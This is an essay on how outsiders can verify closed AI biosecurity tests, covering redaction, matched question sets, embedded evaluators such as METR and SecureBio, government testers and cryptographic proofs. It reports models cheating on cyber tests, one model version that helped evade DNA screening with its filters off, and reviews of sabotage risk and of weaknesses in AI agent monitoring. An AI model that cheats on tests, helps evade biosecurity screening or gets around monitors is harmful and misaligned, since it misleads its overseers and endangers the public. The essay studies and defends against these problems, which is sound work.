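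| VCT | A description and scores | Moderate to high; real troubleshooting without explicit hazards | Moderate; several companies have the questions |
| Simulated work with harmless organisms | A short description | Moderate; long practical tasks in an ideal laboratory | Low while the tasks stay private |
| Bio-Probe | A short description | Low; predicts research results in general | Very low until the academics publish |

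WMDP and LABBench2 are easy to inspect, but they are too far from the threat to support a strong claim about a capable model. Secret tests are not necessarily closer to it. Bio-Probe is closed because publication would spoil it, and a reader who assumed that every secret test was closely tied to a weapon would overestimate what Bio-Probe measures.

### One redacted question

One redacted question shows what sort of task a closed test uses, but not what the rest of the test covers, and the developer can choose the best question to publish.

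Outsiders could pick the question numbers themselves to prevent the developer from choosing flattering examples. If a fifth of the questions have a fault that is still visible after redaction, one question chosen at random has a 20 per cent chance of exposing it, and five have a 67 per cent chance. Five redacted questions from a set of 120 would reveal little to an attacker, but the developer would need the right to replace any that remained hazardous and should report how often it did so.

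Redaction also hides some faults. A virologist who doesn't know which virus a question concerns may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct. The published sample can show that a task is realistic, but readers would still have to trust the answer key.

### Public and private sets that match

A more ambitious compromise is to write a public practice set and a matching private set. Critics could read the practice questions, and the developer would base its decisions on the private ones. SecureBio already recommends private holdout sets for catching models that have memorised a test. It also recommends canary strings, distinctive markers that help people detect a test's text in training data.

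To catch memorisation, a developer can divide its test questions at random into a public set and a private set. If a model later does much better on the public set, it has probably seen those questions. But a random division puts hazardous questions in both sets, so the developer can use this method only if every question is safe to publish. Otherwise, it has to keep the hazardous questions private to prevent misuse, and the two sets then differ in how hazardous their questions are, which is the difference critics care about.

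Li and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a public test set can give similar results to a more hazardous private one. They filtered 122 sensitive biology questions out of WMDP, kept them private, and tested two models on them. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

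The result is encouraging but limited. With only 122 private questions, the difference between the sets before unlearning has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The scores after unlearning add little evidence, because the same procedure also reduced both models' scores on MMLU's ordinary virology questions to roughly the level of guessing. A set of harmless virology questions might therefore have appeared to match too. Both models were also small and from 2023, and the public and private questions came from the same project. The comparison suggests that the hazardous facts were about as easy for the models as the others, but it can't show that either set measures practical help.

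Better evidence would include many more questions. For a model that scores 60 per cent, a developer would need about 740 questions in each set to estimate the difference between its scores to within five points. The developer would also need to test models from several companies, including some that are unusually strong in biology for their general ability, to see whether a model that improves on one set improves equally on the other. It would need to report refusals separately, because a model may refuse more of the private questions.

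Another useful check is to train a copy of a model on the public questions. If its public score jumps and its private score barely moves, the public score has become a poor guide to the private one, even if the two scores matched before. Experts could also read both sets without knowing which is which and record the skill and the stage of work that each question requires. The developer could publish how often their ratings matched without naming any stage. These checks would need repeating as models improve, since two sets that are equally hard for one generation may not be equally hard for the next.

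Even two closely matched sets may both be poor guides to real outcomes. Suppose that, across many models, public and private scores correlate at 0.9, and private scores correlate at 0.6 with how much the models help people in a laboratory. The correlation r between public scores and real help then lies between

0.9 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.54 ± 0.35

or anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. Only a direct comparison with laboratory results can narrow that range.

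SecureBio suggests a way to begin without repeating an expensive trial for every model. Researchers would record where an AI model failed to help participants overcome a difficulty, then check whether the same model also failed test questions about that difficulty. If a newer model answered those questions correctly, a smaller trial could show whether people now overcame it. Researchers could do this with harmless organisms and publish the questions, so that outsiders could both read them and see evidence of how well they substitute for a trial.

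## Whether reviewers with private access can stand in for the public

Until researchers make such comparisons, the tests that most closely match a threat will mostly stay secret. A developer can still let a few outsiders read the questions and report their findings publicly. The public then has to trust these reviewers, and whether that is better than trusting the developer depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see and publish.

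Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders can confirm a developer's claims, test a model by independent methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. A developer that cites an outside review should say which of these the reviewers did, because an expert who contributes a new test has not confirmed the results of the old ones.

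### The terms of a review

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association whose members include SecureBio, has a standard for independent assessments called AEF-1. SecureBio helped write it, and the table shows how SecureBio applies the standard's five headings.

| AEF-1 heading | What SecureBio undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Ask for the model as it will launch and for versions without filters or safety training; state publicly if its access was insufficient |
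| Conflicts of interest | Disclose any funding from the developer; refuse funding that depends on the results |
| Autonomy | Choose the methods and write the public report itself, after letting the developer identify confidential business information |
| Methods and results | Disclose the tests, tools, settings and model versions |
| Sensitive information | Withhold infohazards and protected intellectual property; state whether this materially affects the conclusions |

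SecureBio doesn't let developers use redaction to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings, or decide for themselves what counts as an infohazard. It checks whether the material belongs to a set of hazardous questions that models should refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments.

The arrangement has weaknesses. SecureBio reviews its own compliance with a standard it helped to write. It also keeps private tests, and it withholds the solutions from developers and reports only summary statistics so that nobody can train a model to pass particular questions. This precaution is sensible, but it rules out publishing results by question, because a developer that knew the questions might be able to match the results to them. Someone other than SecureBio therefore has to check whether its tests are valid.

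Embedded evaluators can see much more of a company's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto publication, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reported. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

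OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. The scope might leave out the dangerous capability test that critics most doubt, and a delay of a few weeks could keep a finding from the public until after the model's release.

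### A fault that SecureBio found before launch

The GPT-6.2 Astra assessment shows how useful private access can be. With its external filters off, an early version of the model almost never refused to help evade DNA screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI corrected it before launch. In versions with the full safeguards, the filters had blocked the task throughout, but SecureBio still considered the fault important because an attacker might get past the filters and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but a user might have been able to apply the same advice to the dangerous sequence.

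The public could not have found this fault because nobody outside the review had a version with the filters off. Readers can understand the finding without seeing the test, since refusals are easy to recognise and count.

SecureBio measured the correction on the benchmark that had exposed the fault. After the face recognition audits, companies fixed the problem that auditors had publicised but not a similar one, so it would be worth checking whether the model also refuses related requests that OpenAI did not know about. SecureBio keeps some sets of questions entirely private and regularly compares models' results on them with results on its other questions.

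The scores on biological knowledge are harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biology. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in ability. Readers who can't see the questions have to rely on SecureBio to judge whether the lower scores reflect a real weakness, quirks in the questions, or chance.

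All of this evidence came from SecureBio's own tests. SecureBio's published summary does not assess OpenAI's tests, such as the simulated laboratory exercise with three harmless organisms. Readers therefore learn more about the model from the assessment, but not whether OpenAI's tests measure what the company believes they measure.

### What METR could and could not discuss

Reviewers with private access can see a great deal of evidence that they cannot share. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, with the effort of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models free of charge, mostly for data analysis.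 According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the internal data included training compute, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything a reviewer gains from private access. METR said that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

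Readers can examine part of the case themselves and argue for lower estimates if they prefer them. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index combining benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Nobody outside can do the same with the redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Delegated review is weakest when evidence is this ambiguous, because readers receive one group's judgement and can't tell how easily another group might have reached a different one. That problem doesn't arise with a count of a model's refusals, which would be the same from any competent reviewer.

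#### Secrets from rivals and secrets from attackers

Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". They protected Anthropic from competitors rather than protecting the public from weapons makers, so they do not show how a developer would treat a reviewer's findings about hazardous test content.

METR's table would work as well for a biology test. A reviewer could list the questions, answer key, rubric and transcripts, and state which it had read, which it could discuss and how much its conclusion depended on each. METR found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing what had been redacted. A biology reviewer would have the same difficulty if a test covered a route to harm that few people had considered. The reviewer might have to report only that the test covered one more topic.

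Commercial secrets and hazardous test content call for different reviewers. A university virologist could usually read a company's training data figures without harming the company, while a rival developer could not. But a rival may be an acceptable reader of a hazardous answer key if it protects the key well, and the Frontier Model Forum's trusted networks do include other developers. Hazardous content may also need to stay secret for longer, because a list of the steps where virus experiments fail could stay dangerous for years, while training methods lose their value as competitors catch up.

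A dispute in the British parliament concerns who else may see the redacted evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full METR report, and the company refused on 4 December. In its letter to the committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off it was still assessing.

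In a reply the same day, also titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Anthropic can answer that every extra reader might leak the information, and that helping rivals move faster would be a safety problem as well as a commercial one, since the company has called for the whole industry to slow down. Byrne's argument would also apply to a closed biology test, but members of parliament would learn little from a virology answer key unless a scientist with the right clearance read it for them.

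### Comparing the private and public versions

METR has shown that a reviewer can catch a misleading summary without publishing the confidential evidence behind it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

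The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A developer could mislead readers about a biology test in the same way, for example by reporting that its experts found a model unlikely to help a beginner when private notes show that the experts were almost evenly divided.

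Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, compared the versions of another part of the August report. The review was a lighter one for METR, based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

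A reviewer can also judge the redactions. METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) again read the unredacted version and assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. This is close to the attestation that STREAM gives credit for.

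But a company can leave evidence out of a report altogether, so that reviewers have no redaction to judge. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that outsiders could not see. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comments on, and METR did not review whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate. California's redaction rules also do not cover evidence that a company leaves out altogether.

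### Whether the reviewer judged the test or only ran it

Carefully rerunning a flawed test reproduces its flaws. To find them, a reviewer has to ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as METR did in May 2026 with the February report's section on research automation. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was the survey of how its staff used the model.

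METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

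METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. METR gave readers more than a simple endorsement would have, because it separated the conclusion from Anthropic's case for it. It also published its original review and an update that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had changed.

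The table compares this with other recent reviews, including one listed in METR's *Updates*.

| Review | What the reviewers did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Ran their own tests on several versions of the model | Whether OpenAI's tests measure the danger |
| METR on Anthropic's February report, May 2026 | Judged whether the evidence supported the conclusion | Whether Anthropic should have published more of the evidence |
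| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Analysed internal data and reached their own conclusion | Whether other experts would interpret the redacted evidence differently |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents, October 2026 | Spent three weeks attacking the system and found new weaknesses | How many weaknesses they missed |

In none of these four reviews did outsiders judge the questions, answer key and rubric of a developer's closed biology test. For the invented test of 200 questions about failed virus experiments, an attestation that did so might read:

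> We read all 200 questions and rubrics. Before seeing the rubrics, two virologists answered 60 questions chosen at random, and they disagreed with the rubric on seven. The test omits 19 of the 60 steps on the experts' list, including four where we think beginners often give up. In our view, a low score would not show that the model cannot help a beginner.

A critic would learn from this whether the omitted steps matter, which could not be determined from the public answers in the datasheet. It would give an attacker almost no information.

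A reviewer with little time could check a random sample of the questions. If 20 of the 200 were faulty, a reviewer who read 30 would have only about a 3 per cent chance of missing all the faulty ones, provided that an expert could spot each fault. The reviewer would still need the full list of steps, because no sample of the questions can show what the test leaves out.

### Verdicts and evidence

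Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and asks them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It hopes this will narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

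In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about the danger of people losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. She also argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this danger. She therefore wants evaluators to investigate as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

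She expects three benefits. Companies could learn one another's methods in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from rapid progress, could help set safety standards. Other experts could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

For biology tests, the first of these benefits is the easiest to obtain privately. Major developers already share SecureBio's virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, although Cotra thinks private sharing between competitors is very difficult. Outside scientists could contribute under a scheme like the one IBBIS runs for the Microsoft data, but only if a committee admitted them.

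If reviewers are to stand in for the public, it matters most that readers can judge the reviewers, which is harder when the evidence is hazardous. One possibility is to test the reviewers. Before a review, a second group of experts could put ten deliberate errors into the answer key and tell nobody else which they were. Suppose the reviewers find eight of the ten, as well as four genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the key probably contained about five genuine errors, of which one remains. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, as critics of LAB-Bench pointed out. But the developer could publish the result without revealing any questions, and it would give readers some evidence of how good the reviewers were.

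Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and must redact some intellectual property. For example, METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face explained its methods but left out its prompts and code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. Six weeks after her essay, METR published the Anthropic assessment but left out most of the most informative evidence. Readers still learned more than they would have without the assessment, because Anthropic had allowed the investigation and METR was open about the gaps. But they could not weigh the main evidence for themselves, as Cotra had hoped they could.

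*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, also warns against treating access as an end in itself and asks how to make its results useful. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A closed biology test is hard to repeat unless its owner lets a second team use the questions. A developer that wants others to trust its reviewer's verdict could therefore invite another reviewer to work separately and publish how often the two agreed.

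### Who pays, and who can end the review

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title question with a blunt "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to step aside. He also thinks it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

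METR's record is better than this suggests. It has published criticism that embarrassed Anthropic, including about a miscounted survey answer, and it found that the July models might have crossed a warning threshold, which was not in the company's interest. In its reviews of May, October and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low. A sceptic could see this as leniency, but an honest reviewer would be expected to agree too if the risk really was low, so the reviews' conclusions don't settle whether METR was lenient.

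The objection about staffing may weaken, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, but more money would not let it stay when a company wanted it to leave. METR also said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. After the 2025 pilot review, it acknowledged that its practices would not have withstood a developer trying to game the process.

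Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, which removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, and it discloses this. Neither solution is easy to copy, because donors may lose interest and a small evaluator may need its next contract. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* therefore proposes a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum and paid for by the leading AI companies.

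This resembles the common fund under which environmental auditors reported more accurately. It would stop a single company from punishing an evaluator by withholding payment, but if the companies' association controlled the fund, evaluators would still have reason not to upset the industry. A fund also wouldn't protect access, so an evaluator that displeases a company may still lose its chance to see the next model.

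### Government testers

Governments can pay their own testers and give them classified information about threats. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many of its general findings. It has reported, for example, that leading models outperformed experts in biology and chemistry and that models cheated on cyber tests. It also sometimes discloses problems with its own tests. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), AISI reported that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It added that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

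Government testers do not aim to publish everything. AISI's summary of Canadian advice on what evaluators should share also lists cyber datasets and ways to bypass a model's safeguards among the details to withhold. The same series of posts includes French advice that evaluators with little time or access should first identify which results could affect a decision. For a closed biology test, reviewers might first read the questions that determine whether a model crosses a threshold, before the hundreds that all models already answer correctly.

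AISI also depends on companies' cooperation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI had not been able to verify how well the final version of the safeguards worked. Transformer also points out that companies need not act on what government testers tell them. SecureBio was in a better position with GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI gave it the corrected versions before launch.

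*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI. In a written answer to the House of Commons on 3 December, *USA* (UK Parliament, 2026), a Foreign Office minister said that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before their release. The answer does not list the models. Both statements can be true, but the public can't tell which models AISI has tested unless someone publishes a list of them and of the models that companies declined to submit, and such a list would contain nothing hazardous.

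The US government has disclosed even less about its own arrangements. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not release information about how the government tests AI models. The government has good reasons to keep classified threat models and hazardous questions secret, but those reasons don't apply to the general subjects of the tests, the testers' qualifications or what happens when a model does badly. Without those facts, outsiders can't judge whether a government's approval of a model is evidence of how dangerous the model is. METR's heavily redacted report at least made clear which evidence was missing.

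### The security cost of sharing

Every outside reviewer who receives a hazardous test is another target for thieves. In *Update on Security at METR*, published in August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and used a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

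These incidents show that people try to attack evaluators, but not that evaluators are less secure than AI companies, which hold far more secrets and may disclose attacks less readily. If each organisation that holds a test has, to take an invented figure, a 2 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one loss is 2 per cent with one holder and about 11 per cent with six. A developer that shares a full answer key with six reviewers should expect each of them to contribute enough to justify the added risk.

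Reviewers can avoid making another copy by reading the material on the developer's machines. METR's staff at Anthropic already use company equipment. But a company that owns the machines could see which files a reviewer opens and cut off access at any time.

An evaluator that writes its own test has the opposite problem, because it wants to keep the questions from the developer. SecureBio withholds its solutions from companies and does not share its most private sets with anyone. But to run a test, it has to send the questions to the model, which normally runs on computers the developer controls. A developer that stored those requests could read the questions.

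## What cryptography and secure computing can prove about a closed test

An evaluator such as SecureBio has to trust developers not to read its questions, and the public has to trust both to report honestly what they ran. Cryptography and secure hardware can replace some of this trust with evidence that others can check.

Readers of a closed test's results might want proof that the developer fixed the questions and thresholds in advance, ran the test as stated, and released the same model it tested. The table shows how far each method can prove these facts.

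| Method | In brief | Fixed in advance | Run as stated | Same model as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the test | Yes | No | No |
| Hashmark | The test's makers publish the questions with scrambled answers | Yes | Only to people who can run the model themselves | No |
| Secure hardware | A sealed computer runs the test and signs the result | Only with an earlier fingerprint | Yes | Yes, if sealed computers also serve the users |
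| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer proves mathematically that its secret model gave the answers | Only with an earlier fingerprint | Yes, apart from human grading | Yes, if it also proves the answers it gives users |
| Inference verification | Someone checks that outputs came from a particular model | No | In part | Yes, to whoever can make the checks |

### Publishing a fingerprint first

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or to create a second file with the same fingerprint.

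For the invented test of 200 questions about failed virus experiments, a hash commitment would take four steps:

1. The developer puts the questions, rubrics, danger threshold and elicitation plan in one file and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the file's fingerprint, with the date.
3. It runs the test and publishes the score.
4. A reviewer with private access computes the fingerprint again and confirms that it matches.

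The random number is there because some contents are easy to guess. If the developer hashed only its threshold, a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

A commitment takes almost no effort to publish and would show whether a threshold was set before the score was known. OpenAI published both together for GPT-6 Astra, so readers could not tell. Because the thresholds are harmless, OpenAI could also have published the thresholds themselves beforehand. Commitments are more useful for questions and rubrics that have to stay secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests sharing the hash of a private test so that a company can show improvement from one model to the next without revealing the test.

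The date on a published fingerprint proves only that the file existed by then. A developer could run the test privately, adjust the threshold and then publish the fingerprint. Requiring publication before the model finishes training would leave less opportunity for this. The developer could also publish fingerprints of several versions and later show the reviewer only the most convenient one. A numbered public log that gives a reason for each abandoned test would make that harder.

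Each question can also have its own fingerprint. If outsiders then choose five question numbers for redacted publication, they can check that the developer did not write those questions later to make the test look good. The developer would need to hash the redacted versions in advance as well, because any redaction, such as removing the name of a virus, changes the fingerprint. If an expert finds a mistake in the answer key, the developer can publish a second fingerprint for the corrected version and report the score under both versions.

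### Public questions with scrambled answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a test that anyone could run without seeing the correct answers. Experts write questions and hash the answers, mixing each question into the hash so that an attacker cannot reuse work done on another question. An organiser sends the questions to the other experts, who answer those they can and hash their answers in the same way. The organiser, who never needs to see a readable answer, keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match, then publishes the questions with the hashed answers. To test a model, a developer hashes the model's answer and checks it against the published hash.

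Passwords are protected in a similar way, and attackers break both by guessing, so Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function. With one suggested setting, an ordinary processor core can make about one guess a minute.

| Kind of answer | Possible answers | Time to try them all on one core |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Ten true-or-false statements | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | About 17 hours |
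| One name from a list of 100,000 chemicals | 100,000 | About 69 days |

An attacker who rented 1,000 cores could get through the whole list of chemicals in under two hours. Hashing would also do little to protect SecureBio's virology questions, which have four to ten statements each. A free-text answer may take far more guesses, but a model can shorten the search by ranking the most likely answers. If the right answer is among its first 100, the attacker needs at most 100 minutes. Bricman replies that such a model already had some of the knowledge, but accepts that confirming the right guess would still help an attacker.

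The method also works only if experts and models write the answer in exactly the same way, because "7 hours" and "seven hours" have different hashes. It therefore can't be used for most practical advice, which graders score with a rubric. It could also mark correct answers wrong because of their format, as GSM8K's grading program did, and readers could not see the key to find out why a good model had failed.

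Hashmarks leave the questions exposed, so an attacker still gets the experts' list of difficult steps. Bricman suggests hiding the serious questions among harmless ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If one question in ten is serious, a model could score 90 per cent and miss every serious question, though he thinks this extremely unlikely. The method also does not prevent a developer from falsely claiming that its model did badly. Hashmarks therefore suit a narrow set of questions that are safe to read and have short answers that are dangerous and hard to guess.

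### A sealed computer that runs the test

Some processors can run a program in a secure enclave, a sealed environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Engineers call the chip's signed record of what it ran an attestation, but the term "hardware signature" avoids confusion with an expert's attestation about a test. The chip's record only identifies software and data and does not evaluate them.

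Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run a private test on a private model:

1. An enclave starts up with software that both sides can inspect. The chip signs the software's fingerprint, using a secret key that nobody can extract from the hardware.
2. The developer and the evaluator check the signature. One encrypts the model and the other encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
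3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a record linking the result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the testing program, and the record goes into a public log.

An enclave can later serve the model to users, after checking that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log. Users then know they are using the tested model.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on three public tests with 500 prompts each. They had to compress the model to fit the enclave, and it scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version outside the enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's lower headline figure, 21.7 times, compares the graphics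 chip with a general-purpose processor that was not using an enclave.

Most of that cost arose because the enclave had no graphics chip. NVIDIA's H100 chip now supports enclaves, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's own estimate that this reduces computing speed by less than 5 per cent.

#### From stand-ins to a real model

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested an H100 enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the pilot. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Computation took only 71 seconds of that, and people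 spent the rest agreeing on what to run and approving it.

Two years later, the participants used material that they did want to protect. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. AVERI used prompts from a reserve set belonging to the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, and some concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

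This is a direct answer to SecureBio's problem, and it shows that two organisations can agree to such a test. But the technical report gives no scores, so readers learn nothing new from it about the model's dangers.

The test also still required some trust in Google. An enclave protects its user only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against the user, and here the cloud provider also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running, and outsiders could not rebuild all the software from its source to confirm that it matched. Trask and colleagues wanted any hidden code to use only approved functions that cannot send data out, but removing Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

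Model size is the other obstacle. The pilot used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of AI verification researchers, reports that the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. Two terabytes would fill the memory of 25 H100s, and enclaves are not yet practical at that scale. Enclaves also give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine. Running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware would make a false result less likely, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken enclave could then leak the questions.

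### Mathematical proof instead of a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For an AI model, the statement might be "a model with this fingerprint gave this answer to this question", and the secret is the model's weights. Software turns the model's calculations into a very large set of equations. The developer produces a proof that its weights satisfy these equations, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip.

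South and colleagues built a general system of this kind. The developer converts the model into equations, which produces one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer then runs the model on the test, proves each answer and combines the proofs into a claim about the score. If a user later doubts that an answer came from the tested model, the developer can use the same fingerprint to prove that it did.

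For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters (individual weights), making one proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and required a 219-gigabyte key. Checking the proof took under three seconds. Each proof covered only one token, so proving 200 answers of 100 tokens each would have taken one machine about 21 months, although many machines could share the work.

Researchers have since made proofs far cheaper. *Sable* (2026), which describes a proof system for a model with 32 billion parameters, compares several methods by the time they take per parameter and token. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second. A newer system called FlashProve takes 0.56, on a single H100. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion parameters that uses 16.15 billion of them for each token, so the time per token is

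0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 16.15 × 10⁹ ≈ 0.009 seconds

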